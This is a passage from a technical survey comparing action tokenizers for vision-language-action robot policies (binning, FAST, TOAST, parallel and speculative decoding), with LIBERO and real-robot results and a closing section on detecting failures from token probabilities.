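| MiniVLA | 8 | 7 | 0.7 s | 11.1 | 82.6% |
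| FAST | 20 | 24 | 1.5 s | 13.1 | 90.6% |
| ActionCodec | 20 | 16 | 0.9 s | 22.0 | 95.5% |

These success rates don't reflect the delays, because the simulator paused for them. On a real arm that needs 20 actions per second, only ActionCodec would keep up.

Dong and colleagues used eight-step chunks for binning in their main comparison because they considered 140 tokens per chunk too many. They caution that the table compares complete methods in practical configurations, without matching chunk lengths or token counts. At equal chunk length, binning would look even worse, with 3.5% success to FAST's 90.6%. But sequence length can't be the only reason for binning's poor results, since on 20-step chunks the text baseline did better than binning despite using more than five times as many tokens.

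With eight-step chunks, the binned policy succeeded in 71.0% of trials on the object suite but only 27.4% on the goal suite, where the scene stays the same and only the instruction identifies the task. The text baseline showed the same pattern, while FAST reached 89.2% on the goal suite. The binned and text policies may have learned plausible movements without learning to use the instruction to choose between them.

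Shirai and colleagues found the small gap in October 2026, when they introduced TOAST, a variant of FAST. They used PaliGemma, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, also without robot pretraining. Every tokenizer encoded ten-step chunks. They trained each policy three times with different random seeds and tested each copy in 2,000 trials. Binning succeeded in 89.5% of trials, the released universal version of FAST (FAST+) in 85.7%, and VQ-VLA in 82.8%. A version of FAST that they rebuilt from DROID data with a smaller vocabulary succeeded in 92.4%.

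Binning scored 2.9 points below one version of FAST and 3.8 points above another. In this experiment, the compressed tokenizer's vocabulary mattered more than whether the tokens were readable. The 2.9-point gap is larger than chance variation between trials would explain, but results also vary between training runs. Shirai and colleagues compared each tokenizer with TOAST using a method that accounts for both kinds of variation, and binning's 1.9-point shortfall was not statistically significant.

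### Differences in training

Binning scored 53.4% in Dong and colleagues' study and 89.5% in Shirai and colleagues'. Chunk length does not explain the gap, because the binned chunks were eight steps long in one study and ten in the other. The amount of training does not explain it either, because Shirai and colleagues' more successful policy saw a quarter as many examples. They trained on 32 examples per training step, or 0.96 million in all, while Dong and colleagues trained on 128 per step, or 3.84 million in all.

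Several other settings differed. Dong and colleagues divided each action dimension into 1,000 intervals and Shirai and colleagues into 256, so each token in the larger vocabulary had fewer training examples. Dong and colleagues' peak learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the network, was four times as high. The base models also differed, and Shirai and colleagues expressed actions relative to the arm's current state. Neither team varied these settings one at a time for binning.

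VLA-0 makes the low scores more puzzling. It reached 94.7% with actions written as whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, while the text baseline in the ActionCodec study, which seems to follow the same idea, reached only 49.6%. But that baseline writes raw values as a Python list, at more than five tokens per number. Dong and colleagues cite Hancock et al. for it, who in *Actions as Language* describe movements in natural language and train only a small set of added weights so that the model keeps its general knowledge, whereas training the baseline changes all the weights. Dong and colleagues cite VLA-0 as the basis for their binning, which has a similar number of intervals but uses new tokens instead of ordinary numerals.

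Goyal and colleagues also used a more elaborate procedure, in which VLA-0 predicts a new chunk at every control step and the robot executes the average of all its predictions for that moment. Success fell to 92.0% without this averaging, to 93.2% with 250 intervals instead of 1,000, and, as mentioned earlier, by 1.2 points without masking in training. If these separate losses simply added up, a version without any of the three features would still score about 89%, far above both baselines.

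The rest of the gap must come from differences that Goyal and colleagues did not test. They trained VLA-0 for 64 passes through the data. If one pass covers the roughly 137,000 moments that Grachev and colleagues took from the LIBERO demonstrations, VLA-0 was trained on about 8.8 million examples, more than twice as many as Dong and colleagues' policies. But Shirai and colleagues' binned policy did well with far fewer examples. VLA-0 also uses a different base model, the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. ActionCodec scored about the same on that model (95.1%) as on SmolVLM2, so Qwen2.5-VL is not better for LIBERO in general. It may still be better at writing numbers, which ActionCodec doesn't require.

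The learning rate is a plausible cause of the differences between studies. It was 0.000005 for VLA-0, 0.000025 in the TOAST study and 0.0001 at its peak in the ActionCodec study. Success with readable values fell as the rate rose, from 94.7% to 89.5% to about 50%. A high rate could damage the number skills that a text-based policy relies on. FAST and ActionCodec worked well at the highest of these rates, possibly because they are less sensitive to it. The pattern is only suggestive, because it comes from three studies that also differ in other ways. Training VLA-0 at Dong and colleagues' learning rate would directly test whether the rate matters.

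Even without knowing what caused these scores, a developer can use the high ones to judge what a readable policy can reach, since a low score shows only that one way of training such a policy failed. The difference between VLA-0's 94.7% and ActionCodec's 95.5% could be due to chance, and neither model had robot pretraining. A version of ActionCodec that predicts tokens in blocks reached 97.4%. Together with the 2.9 points in the TOAST study, these results put the loss from readable tokens on LIBERO at roughly one to three points. But LIBERO is a lenient test for this comparison, since even Grachev and colleagues' lookup program scored 91.7%.

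### How scores for FAST vary between papers

Compressed tokenizers get inconsistent scores too. The results for FAST on LIBERO, including those of studies described earlier, span 31 points:

| Study | Policy with FAST | Success |
|---|---|---|
| NAT | Small VLA, trained on four benchmarks at once | 62.0% |
| Goyal and colleagues | π0-FAST from PaliGemma, no robot pretraining | 71.8% |
| Shirai and colleagues | PaliGemma, universal FAST | 85.7% |
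| Goyal and colleagues | π0-FAST with robot pretraining | 86.0% |
| Dong and colleagues | SmolVLM2, universal FAST | 90.6% |
| Lian and colleagues | Same backbone as ActionPiece | 92.1% |
| Shirai and colleagues | PaliGemma, FAST rebuilt from DROID data | 92.4% |
| ActionCodec2 | G0.5 | 92.8% |

Comparing scores across studies can support opposite conclusions. Goyal and colleagues took their FAST scores from earlier publications instead of training the policies themselves. Readable numbers seem to beat the 71.8% FAST score in their table by 23 points. In the ActionCodec study, the text baseline trails FAST by 41 points.

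Pretraining and the backbone explain part of the spread, but two policies in the table both started from PaliGemma without robot pretraining and still differ by 14 points. Small decoding decisions can have large effects. FAST needs an exact number of coefficients, so Dong and colleagues padded or cut sequences of the wrong length. Without this repair, FAST policies almost never succeeded during most of training, and a team that used the released decoder unchanged might have concluded that FAST rarely works.

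Papers report different control rates for LIBERO. Shirai and colleagues give 10 actions per second and Dong and colleagues give 20, so a one-second chunk takes 70 binned tokens in the first study and 140 in the second. FAST's sequences grow much less with the number of steps, so using one-second chunks puts binning at a disadvantage, although a developer could give a binned policy shorter chunks. Ai2's public leaderboard, *Unified evaluation results for Vision-Language-Action models across robot simulation benchmarks*, carries a warning that its scores may not be directly comparable because evaluation procedures vary.

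All these studies also come from teams promoting their own methods, who have more reason to tune those than the baselines. Readable numbers reached their highest score in the paper that proposed them and some of their lowest in a paper that proposed a learned codebook. Shirai and colleagues' results are somewhat more credible in this respect, because with the full dataset their own tokenizer, TOAST, scored 91.4%, a point below the rebuilt FAST.

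### Learning from fewer demonstrations

Shirai and colleagues also trained every policy on smaller shares of the LIBERO demonstrations. The scores are then well below the maximum, which leaves more room for a difference between tokenizers to show:

| Share of the data | Binning | FAST, rebuilt | FAST, released | BEAST | VQ-VLA | TOAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.5% | 92.4% | 85.7% | 91.5% | 82.8% | 91.4% |
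| Half | 80.0% | 83.8% | 59.4% | 82.6% | 74.7% | 84.9% |
| A quarter | 70.7% | 71.3% | 40.6% | 69.8% | 58.3% | 75.3% |
| An eighth | 56.4% | 55.7% | 30.1% | 55.2% | 46.8% | 60.2% |
| A sixteenth | 37.8% | 34.4% | 17.8% | 37.1% | 31.6% | 42.8% |

Binning trails the rebuilt FAST on the full dataset, but it nearly matches it with a quarter of the data and leads by 3.4 points with a sixteenth. If the network learned much less per demonstration from binned tokens, the gap should have widened as the data shrank. The redundancy that Pertsch and colleagues describe therefore seems to do little harm at ten actions per second.

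Shirai and colleagues attribute part of FAST's weakness with little data to arbitrary token boundaries. In the earlier example of an arm and a gripper, the flattened row was 4, 5, 0, −7, 0, 5, 0, −3, which the tokenizer grouped as (4, 5), (0, −7, 0), (5, 0), (−3). If the vocabulary also contains the necessary pairs, the grouping (4, 5), (0, −7), (0, 5), (0, −3) produces the same motion. FAST always picks one grouping, based on which combinations were frequent in the data used to build its vocabulary, and training penalises the network for predicting the other. With few demonstrations, the network may memorise groupings instead of learning how to move. Binning avoids this problem because each rounded chunk has only one possible token sequence.

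TOAST varies the grouping during training. It assigns a probability p to every token in the vocabulary and scores a sequence t by the product P(t) = Π p(t_i). For each chunk q, it finds the 64 highest-scoring sequences that decode to the same motion and picks one at random, with probability

P(t | q) ≈ P(t)^α / Σ_j P(t_j)^α,

where the sum runs over the 64 candidates. A small α makes the choice nearly even, and a large one almost always selects the top sequence. With a sixteenth of the data, this raised success from 36.0% to 42.8%, compared with the same tokenizer and a fixed grouping. When Shirai and colleagues built the vocabulary from the LIBERO demonstrations alone, the gain was larger, from 37.9% to 49.8%. On four real tasks, such as clearing a table and putting an object in a drawer, average success rose from 35.0% to 50.8%.

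When data are scarce, the best compressed tokenizer therefore still outperforms binning by 5 points with the standard vocabulary and by 12 with the one built from LIBERO. But TOAST's advantage comes from a training technique, and binned policies could benefit from techniques of their own. The masking in VLA-0 also discourages the network from relying on one exact sequence, but Shirai and colleagues didn't combine it with binning.

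TOAST makes compressed tokens easier to read by listing all the coefficients of one dimension before starting on the next, so most of its tokens concern a single joint or direction. Pertsch and colleagues had found FAST's order, which mixes dimensions, more stable. On LIBERO, however, the more readable order did not lower success, which with the full dataset was 91.4% in that order and 91.3% in a mixed order like FAST's.

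### When a wrong token does harm

In the Robomimic comparison by Chen and colleagues described earlier, binning did about as well as the average learned tokenizer with standard training. This average hides a difference between tasks. In Lift, the robot only has to pick up a cube. In Can it moves a can into a bin, and in Square it fits a square nut onto a peg. Success rates when the robot executed four steps before predicting again were:

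| Tokenizer | Lift | Can and Square, average | All three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binning | 96% | 54% | 68% |
| Learned, standard training | 79% | 59% | 65% |
| Learned, ProAct training | 85% | 69% | 75% |

The figures for learned tokenizers are averages over 20 tokenizers and exclude two that failed completely with standard training. Binning did best on the easiest task, but on the two harder tasks it scored 15 points lower than ProAct, Chen and colleagues' improved training method. The best tokenizer with standard training averaged 85% over all three tasks, although choosing the best of 20 after seeing the results overstates what a developer could expect.

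Chen and colleagues explain the differences by what happens when a policy predicts a token sequence other than the one that encodes the demonstrated motion. They distinguish three outcomes:

- In a match, the policy predicts exactly the demonstrated sequence, so the only error is the small one from encoding and decoding.
- In a benign mismatch, it predicts the code of another suitable motion close to the demonstrated one. The error is then at most the distance between the two motions plus the encoding error.
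- In an uncontrolled mismatch, it predicts some other sequence, and nothing in standard training limits how far the decoded motion is from the demonstrated one.

Standard training of a learned tokenizer reduces only the encoding error. Once that error is low enough, it doesn't explain how tokenizers rank by success. In one large group, tokenizers with larger encoding errors even tended to succeed more often.

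This analysis also shows that binning limits the effect of a wrong token. Neighbouring bins represent neighbouring values, so if the policy picks the bin next to the right one, the action changes by less than 0.01 on a range from −1 to 1. Even if one token is wrong by the full range, the average error over the 56 numbers in the chunk rises by only about 0.036. Chen and colleagues estimate that policies on Robomimic can tolerate an average error of roughly 0.04. However, an average can hide a dangerous jump in one step, and one wrong token may lead the policy to predict more wrong tokens.

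ProAct gives learned codes some of the robustness that binning guarantees without any training. While the tokenizer trains, ProAct replaces some tokens with similar ones and trains the decoder to produce the original motion anyway. A slightly wrong token then decodes to a nearly correct movement.

The other part of ProAct makes tokens easier to predict. The policy's average training loss cannot fall below the conditional entropy H(C | O), which measures how much the correct token sequence C varies between demonstrations with the same observation O. When two nearly identical movements get different tokens, this entropy rises and the policy can't predict them as reliably. ProAct adjusts the tokenizer's training so that small changes in a movement are less likely to change its tokens. This lowered the policy's prediction loss by 10 to 12%, while the encoding error rose by 7%.

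Together, the two changes raised average success by 10 to 11 points across three simulated benchmarks. The gains were larger in VLAs and on a real arm, but average success there started low, at 26.2% and 19% respectively. The real-arm tasks were stacking blocks and hanging a cup on a stand. Chen and colleagues tested binning only on Robomimic, and left out techniques such as VLA-0's masking because they might hide a tokenizer's weaknesses. Their results therefore compare the plainest form of binning with learned tokens that had extra help.

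### Real robots

Binning has done worse on real robots than the LIBERO results suggest. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch et al., 2025) compared seven policies for the DROID robot, each starting from either PaliGemma or π0. The policies represented actions by binning, FAST, finite scalar quantization or flow matching. Evaluators chose their own tasks and scenes for the blind paired tests described earlier. After each of the 612 comparisons, they also ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 trials. They scored each trial from 0 to 100 by how far the robot got with the task.

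In the resulting ranking, more expressive action representations placed above simple binning. FAST and finite scalar quantization also placed above flow matching, and π0-FAST was the strongest policy. With 612 trials per policy, the 95% margin of error on an average score is at most about 4 points, which is much more reliable than the usual test with a few dozen trials. When Atreya and colleagues repeated the procedure Pertsch and colleagues had used for FAST, with 44 trials per policy, the resulting ranking agreed less well with the full ranking. Pertsch worked on both FAST and RoboArena, but this is unlikely to have influenced the scores because the evaluators didn't know which policy was running.

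Evaluators' preferences between two policies did not match the progress scores in 11% of comparisons. Some evaluators preferred the policy that moved more quickly or confidently, which could put slow binned policies at a disadvantage. The ranking above avoids this problem because it uses the progress scores. The public leaderboard that grew out of the study is less dependable. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some volunteer evaluation teams often left assigned comparisons unfinished, and the organisers have since marked policies with few trials.

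A ranking does not show how large the loss is. NVIDIA gives success rates for three of these types of policy on its simulated benchmark RoboLab, whose ranking it describes as strongly correlated with RoboArena's. It reports three groups of trials:

| Policy | 420 trials | 840 trials | 220 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 23.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| π0, flow matching | 6.4% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| PaliGemma with binning | 5.7% | 2.7% | 0.5% |

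π0-FAST succeeded at least three times as often as the binned policy in every group. But it also had robot pretraining before its training on DROID, whereas PaliGemma has none. The table can't separate the effect of the tokens from that of the pretraining. The original π0 had the same advantage and still did about as badly as the binned policy, so neither pretraining nor continuous actions guarantee a better result.

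Readable numbers have had some success on a real arm. Goyal and colleagues tested VLA-0 on the SO-100, an inexpensive small robot, with four tasks such as turning a block and picking up a banana. Its success rate was 12.5 percentage points higher than that of SmolVLA, a flow-matching policy pretrained on a large dataset from the same robot. VLA-0 learned from only 100 demonstrations per task and ran without averaging its predictions, which would have required running eight copies of the model at once. It ran at four actions per second, far below the 50 per second of the shirt-folding test, where binned policies made no progress.

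## Whether slow control comes from readable tokens or from generating them one by one

VLA-0 produces four actions per second, which would be far too few for folding shirts. A policy that writes out every value is slow because it needs many tokens and generates them one after another. Only the number of tokens is a result of making the actions readable. Several teams have kept one token per joint at each time step but generated many of them at once, which removes most of the delay.

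### How the delay adds up

When a network generates one token at a time, the time it needs for a chunk is

T_chunk = T_input + N × t_token,

where T_input is the time to read the images and the instruction, N is the number of tokens, and t_token is the time for each. *FASTer*, which combines a learned tokenizer with a VLA built around it, reports both times for a single arm on an RTX 5090 graphics card: 88 ms for the input and 6.4 ms per token. At those speeds, one second of LIBERO motion takes:

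| Tokenizer | Tokens | Time per chunk | Control periods of 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binning | 140 | 984 ms | 19.7 |
| FAST, universal | 24 | 242 ms | 4.8 |
| NAT | 9 | 146 ms | 2.9 |

At 20 Hz, the arm needs a new action every 50 ms. Processing the input alone takes longer than that, so no tokenizer would let this policy use a new image for every action. The robot can still move continuously if it executes one chunk while the network computes the next. With binning, it would barely keep up, since the network needs 984 ms to produce 1,000 ms of motion, and each action would rely on images one to two seconds old. Slower systems would not keep up. Dong and colleagues measured 4.9 seconds for 140 binned tokens, or about 35 ms per token.

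If the network produces several tokens in each pass, the number of passes P replaces the number of tokens:

T_chunk = T_input + P × t_pass.

Generating several tokens in one pass takes little longer than generating one, because the graphics card spends most of the pass loading the network's weights. *FASTer* reports 7.4 ms for a pass that generates seven tokens. If one pass for all 140 binned tokens took 20 ms, the chunk would be ready in 108 ms, sooner than nine compressed tokens generated one by one would be.

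### All the bins in one pass

Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested this idea while developing OpenVLA-OFT. In place of the earlier action tokens, they gave the network empty placeholders and let every position use information from every other. The network then outputs 256 probabilities for each position in a single pass. They tested this with OpenVLA's bins before replacing the bins with continuous values, so the effects of the two changes can be told apart:

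| Output | Actions per chunk | LIBERO | Time per chunk | Actions per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bins, one by one | 1 | 76.5% | 240 ms | 4.2 |
| Bins, in parallel | 8 | 90.2% | 73.5 ms | 108.8 |
| Continuous, regression | 8 | 95.3% | 72.9 ms | 109.7 |
| Continuous, diffusion with 50 passes | 8 | 95.4% | 1,907 ms | 4.2 |

Parallel decoding made the policy 26 times faster, and replacing the bins with regression saved only another 0.6 ms per chunk. Readable tokens therefore had almost no effect on this policy's speed.

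The bins did lower success by 5.1 points, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the bins' lower precision. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a smaller loss when they retrained the binned version for *Discrete Diffusion VLA*. It reached 95.5%, compared with 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT using regression, with wrist-camera images and the robot's own state as inputs.

Liang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL, without robot pretraining, to produce actions in five ways under otherwise identical conditions:

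| Output | LIBERO |
|---|---|
| Bins, one by one | 81.2% |
| FAST | 91.1% |
| Bins, in parallel | 94.2% |
| Continuous diffusion | 94.9% |
| Bins, in parallel with refinement | 95.1% |

With the same bins, switching from one-by-one to parallel decoding raised success by 13 points, and bins with parallel decoding beat FAST by 3 points. Binned policies therefore lose some of their success on LIBERO because they generate tokens one by one. A likely reason is that they can copy the previous action token instead of using the images, while a network that predicts every token at once never receives that token. Liang and colleagues also used the same high learning rate as the ActionCodec study, where binning scored 53.4%, so the rate alone doesn't explain that score.

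None of these comparisons tested parallel bins on the fast tasks where ordinary binning failed. OpenVLA-OFT+, a two-arm version of OpenVLA-OFT, folded shirts at 25 actions per second, but it used continuous values instead of bins. In table clearing, a policy that Driess and colleagues built with OpenVLA-OFT's parallel decoding was quick and followed instructions well, but it had the lowest overall performance of the models they compared.

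### Refining a chunk over several passes

Discrete Diffusion VLA, the model of Liang and colleagues, uses a few passes instead of one. During training, their program hides a random share of the binned tokens in a chunk, and the network learns to fill them in. The loss is

L = −Σ_(i ∈ M) log p(a_i | visible tokens, o),

where M is the set of hidden positions, a_i is the correct token at position i and o is the observation. When the robot runs, all 56 tokens of an eight-step chunk start out hidden. In each of 12 rounds, the network predicts every hidden token, and the program keeps the predictions with the highest confidence. It fixes few tokens in the early rounds and more in the later ones. If the network's confidence in a token it has already fixed drops below a threshold, the program hides that token again, so early mistakes need not persist.

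The model reached 96.4% on LIBERO. On the goal suite, refinement raised success from 95.6% to 96.8%, but with 500 trials per policy that gain could be due to chance. Refinement made a clearer difference when Liang and colleagues reworded the suite's instructions: success fell by 8.0 points for the one-pass policy and by 0.8 for the refined one. Refinement took 69 ms per chunk, compared with 31 ms for one pass and 136 ms for generating the tokens one by one. The 136 ms figure is hard to reconcile with the 240 ms that Kim and colleagues reported for only seven tokens, even allowing for a slower graphics card, so refinement may be more than twice as fast as one-by-one decoding.

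A more recent design generates the chunk in blocks. Lee, Kang and Kuo (2026), in *TBD-VLA*, keep one binned token per dimension and step, and divide 16 steps of motion into blocks of four. The network fills in each block in two passes and then uses it as input for the next. If the robot will execute only eight steps before looking again, the network generates only two blocks. On simulated tasks for a Google robot, blocks of four steps worked better than shorter or longer ones:

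| Steps per block | Passes for eight steps | Time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 223 ms | 84.6% |
| 4 | 4 | 86 ms | 88.7% |
| 16 | 2 | 61 ms | 84.0% |

After pretraining on about 160,000 robot episodes, the policy scored 97.7% on LIBERO and 83.0% on LIBERO-Plus. It took 117 ms per chunk on LIBERO, compared with 208 ms for π0.5 and 1,980 ms for VLA-0. On a real Franka arm, with tasks that included putting bread into a toaster and transferring a liquid, it succeeded in 67.1% of 240 trials, compared with 50.0% for π0.5.

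Tokens that belong to a single step also help a robot cope with the remaining delay. Lee, Kang and Kuo's program keeps the tokens for the steps that the arm will execute during the computation, and the network fills in the rest. With a simulated delay of four steps, this raised the success rate on LIBERO from 72.3% to 93.2%.

Parallel decoding also speeds up policies that use unreadable codes. *FASTer* represents 20 steps of motion with 21 learned tokens and generates them in three blocks of seven, from coarse to fine. Three passes take 22 ms, whereas 21 single-token passes would take 134 ms. In a separate test, block-wise decoding cut the total time from 323 to 140 ms and raised LIBERO success from 95.5% to 96.7%. For a 21-dimensional whole-body robot, *FASTer* needed 237 ms per chunk, compared with 1,100 to 3,000 ms for π0-FAST.

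With so few passes, reading the input takes up 88 of *FASTer*'s 112 ms on LIBERO, so compressing the tokens further could save little time. FAST can't easily use this form of decoding because its sequences vary in length, and Liang and colleagues consider such tokenizers incompatible with their method. Binning, by contrast, always produces the same number of tokens for a given chunk length.

### What a probability means when tokens appear together

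Parallel decoding changes the probabilities that make readable tokens useful to a monitor. One-by-one decoding conditions each token on the earlier ones, whereas a single pass treats the tokens as independent once the observation is given:

p(c_1, …, c_n | o) ≈ Π_i p(c_i | o).

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that OpenVLA-OFT's parallel decoding therefore no longer models the joint distribution explicitly.

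In the earlier example of a cup in the gripper's way, suppose half the demonstrations pass the cup on the left and half on the right. For the eight sideways tokens in a chunk, a perfect one-by-one policy gives the first a probability of 50% and the other seven nearly 100%, while a perfect one-pass policy gives all eight 50%. Zollo and Zemel's confidence score averages the highest probability at each position, so it would be 0.94 for the one-by-one policy and 0.50 for the one-pass policy, although both learned the same behaviour. A monitor that stops the robot when the score is below 0.8 would stop only the one-pass policy.

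The one-pass probabilities are easier for a person to interpret in one respect, because they show the split between left and right at every step. But multiplying them doesn't give the probability of the whole movement. Eight factors of 0.5 give 0.4%, while the true probability of going left is 50%. If the program sampled each token independently, fewer than one chunk in a hundred would go consistently to one side.

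Refinement reduces this problem, because the first tokens the program fixes influence the rest. Each recorded probability depends on which tokens were visible at the time, so a log has to include the round in which the program fixed each token. The order varies from chunk to chunk, although *Fast-dVLA* (2026) finds that one such model, Dream-VLA, tends to fix tokens for earlier time steps first. Fixing several tokens together is fairly safe if each is very probable. If seven tokens each have at least a 99% probability of being right, the probability that all seven are right is at least 93%, however they depend on each other. *CreditDecoding* (2025) describes fixing only very probable tokens together as the main strategy in language models that work this way.

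When a policy has very few possible actions, a network can decode them in parallel and still keep the exact conditional probabilities. *VLN-Flash* (2026) does this for a navigation policy with four actions by evaluating the possible beginnings of a sequence all at once. A sequence of three actions has 4 + 16 = 20 beginnings to evaluate. With 256 bins, a sequence of three tokens would have 256 + 65,536 = 65,792, which is too many for a robot to evaluate at each step.

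Lee, Kang and Kuo change the meaning of a token in another way. Their policy doesn't execute the most probable bin but the average of all bins, weighted by probability:

a = Σ_x p(x) · c(x),

where c(x) is the value at bin x. This raised success from 81.6% to 88.7% on the Google robot tasks, probably because the average can fall between two bins. A log of the most probable tokens would then no longer contain the exact commands. The average can also be a bad choice when the policy is torn between two good ones. If left and right are equally probable, it points straight at the cup.

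### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding also saves time without changing the probabilities. A small draft network guesses several tokens, and the full network checks them in one pass. The program accepts the guesses up to the first one that differs from the full network's choice, so the result is the same as with one-by-one decoding. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *VSpark*, used this method to speed up four policies with compressed tokens by factors of 1.28 to 2.10. Even a speedup of 2.10 times would only cut the 984 ms for a binned chunk to about 470 ms.

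With binned tokens, *Spec-VLA* (2025) can also accept a guess that differs from the full network's choice, provided that its bin is close enough. The token alone is enough to calculate how much a wrong guess matters.

Compressed tokens have no such simple measure. Yoo and colleagues tried the distance between the network's internal token vectors, but for 31% of pairs this ranked tokens differently from the distance between the decoded movements. When they replaced a single token in a complete FAST sequence, 18% of the replacements did not decode to a valid action. Accepting close guesses in π0-FAST raised the speed-up from 1.60 to 1.90 times but lowered the success rate from 91.7% to 71.4%. Readable tokens therefore have a speed advantage here, though a policy that accepts close guesses sometimes executes a movement that the full network did not choose. Yoo and colleagues cite a finding from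 *WA-SpecDec* (2026) that such deviations do the most harm near contact, which is when an accurate record matters most for monitoring.

### Policies that use tokens only in training

Many developers avoid slow decoding by having a continuous head control the robot, as in knowledge insulation, the method of Driess and colleagues. The policy then generates no action tokens at run time, so an auditor has none to inspect.

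In that method, FAST tokens only help to train the vision-language model, and a smaller network, the action expert, produces the movements. The FAST tokens and the continuous actions can't use information from each other. π0-FAST took twice as long as this policy on table clearing.

The tokenizer still affects how well the larger model learns. When Driess and colleagues replaced FAST with binning during training, the policy did worse than with FAST but better than with continuous actions alone. Binning only every fifth step worked better than binning every step, as expected from the argument about redundancy. But training with readable tokens would not make the robot easier to inspect while it runs, because it doesn't generate those tokens then.

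The larger model has learned to generate tokens, so an auditor could have it produce them alongside the movement. These tokens would be a separate prediction, though, and aren't guaranteed to match what the action expert sends to the motors. Some of these policies also produce readable text. *π0.5* (2025) describes a model that produces both the movements and a text description of its next subtask, such as picking up a plate. A person can read in this text what the robot is meant to do next, but not exactly how it will move.

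## Whether readable tokens help people find and correct failures

Defenders of readable tokens expect them to help people notice that a robot is failing, find the cause and correct it. Several teams have used token probabilities to predict failures, and one has let people steer a robot by changing its tokens. No published study seems to have tested whether people or programs can use action tokens to find the cause of a failure.

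### Detecting a failure from token probabilities

A policy that gives low probabilities to the tokens it chooses may be in an unfamiliar situation and about to fail. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, tested this idea on OpenVLA, which uses binning, and on π0-FAST. Each policy attempted LIBERO's ten long tasks 50 times. For a prediction of m tokens with probabilities p_1, …, p_m, two of the failure scores were

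max_i (−log p_i) and −(1/m) Σ_i log p_i.

The maximum depends only on the least probable token, while the average uses every token. Two other scores use entropy, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many possible tokens.

Gu and colleagues compared these scores with their own detector, a small network that takes its input from the VLA's last layer. They trained it on runs labelled only as successes or failures, and kept three of the ten tasks out of training to test it on unfamiliar ones. Failed runs last longer in LIBERO, and a detector could do well just by counting steps, so Gu and colleagues scored every run of a task over the same number of steps.

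The table gives the ROC-AUC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Failure score | OpenVLA, familiar tasks | OpenVLA, new tasks | π0-FAST, familiar tasks | π0-FAST, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least probable token | 50.3 | 53.8 | 61.3 | 69.4 |
| Average token probability | 44.1 | 51.6 | 52.5 | 58.0 |
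| Highest entropy | 52.9 | 53.1 | 46.7 | 63.0 |
| Average entropy | 45.3 | 50.0 | 50.9 | 58.6 |
| Spread of ten sampled actions | 62.8 | 65.4 | 77.0 | 74.5 |
| SAFE, simple network | 72.7 | 73.5 | 90.1 | 80.4 |
| SAFE, recurrent network | 70.2 | 72.5 | 93.0 | 84.5 |

For OpenVLA, the token scores were barely better than guessing, and some were worse. They did somewhat better for π0-FAST, whose tokens people can't read. If readability made the probabilities more informative, we would expect the opposite, but the experiment doesn't isolate the tokenizer because the two policies are different models and fail in different ways. OpenVLA usually froze or shook in place, while π0-FAST made erratic movements that often took the arm out of the camera's view. A frozen policy may keep giving high probabilities to the same few commands, in which case its confidence wouldn't reveal the failure.

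The hidden features did much better for both policies. A VLA computes its token probabilities from its last layer, so the probabilities can't contain any information that the layer lacks. Averaging the probabilities or taking their maximum discards even more information.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, confirmed the poor result for OpenVLA. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures a detector catches and the share of successes it does not flag. The four token scores reached between 0.49 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Their own detector, which uses hidden features, reached 0.85 on familiar tasks and 0.83 on new ones. It learns to locate the moment a run goes wrong from labels that give only the final outcome. They tested no policy that acts through compressed tokens, so the better result for FAST depends on the experiment by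 Gu and colleagues.

None of the four token scores uses readability, because each combines all the tokens into one number and ignores which dimension a binned token belongs to. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) keeps the dimensions separate and calculates how large OpenVLA's commands are in each one and how much they change from one step to the next. The test covered 1,400 runs of LIBERO tasks with changes such as altered cameras, lighting and instructions. After 60 actions, the ROC-AUC was 77.6 with these movement features alone, 83.4 with hidden features and a prediction of what had been altered, and 85.0 with everything together.

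Separate dimensions therefore add some information, but Zhu and colleagues took them from the decoded commands, which a FAST policy also produces. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) needed even less in *ActProbe*. Their detector uses the overall size of the decoded commands, how much they differ from the policy's previous ones, the elapsed time and the task description. In the first quarter of OpenVLA's runs, it scored higher than SAFE's simple network on new tasks (73.8 to 67.9) but lower on familiar ones (76.3 to 80.9). It also worked on π0 and π0.5, which produce movements without tokens.

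False alarms are a problem for all these methods. By the 60th action, Zhu and colleagues' detector had raised an alarm in 84% of the runs that later failed, but also in 51% of those that succeeded. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a detector on OpenVLA's hidden features to recognise the steps just before a failure. Its ROC-AUC was 97.2, compared with 49.6 for disagreement between actions. But it also gave an average of 3.3 warnings per run when there was no visual disturbance, and its training and test runs shared the same tasks and starting states. On a real Franka arm, no method that Gu and colleagues tried scored above 64 on new tasks.

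### A separate confidence for each dimension

Researchers have measured a benefit from having a separate probability for each action dimension only in confidence calibration. A policy is well calibrated if it succeeds in 80% of the trials where its confidence is 80%. Zollo and Zemel measured calibration error by grouping trials by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and success rate across the groups.

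They examined OpenVLA and MolmoAct, another VLA that has its own tokens for each dimension. The error was up to twice as large in some dimensions as in others, and no dimension was consistently the worst. They therefore corrected each dimension separately before averaging:

c = (1/D) Σ_d σ(α_d · max_k p_k^(d) + β_d).

Here σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constants α_d and β_d stretch and shift the confidence for dimension d, and Zollo and Zemel fitted them on a fifth of the trials. Correcting each dimension separately consistently lowered the error compared with a single correction for the averaged confidence, by almost 20% in some cases. They couldn't apply the method to NORA or UniVLA because those models' tokens mix the dimensions.

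This is a real but modest advantage of readable tokens. Zollo and Zemel also reduced calibration error by rewording the instruction in 20 ways and averaging the confidences, which works with any kind of token. For OpenVLA, the reduction reached about 40%. The two percentages have different baselines, since the rewording results are relative to uncorrected confidences.

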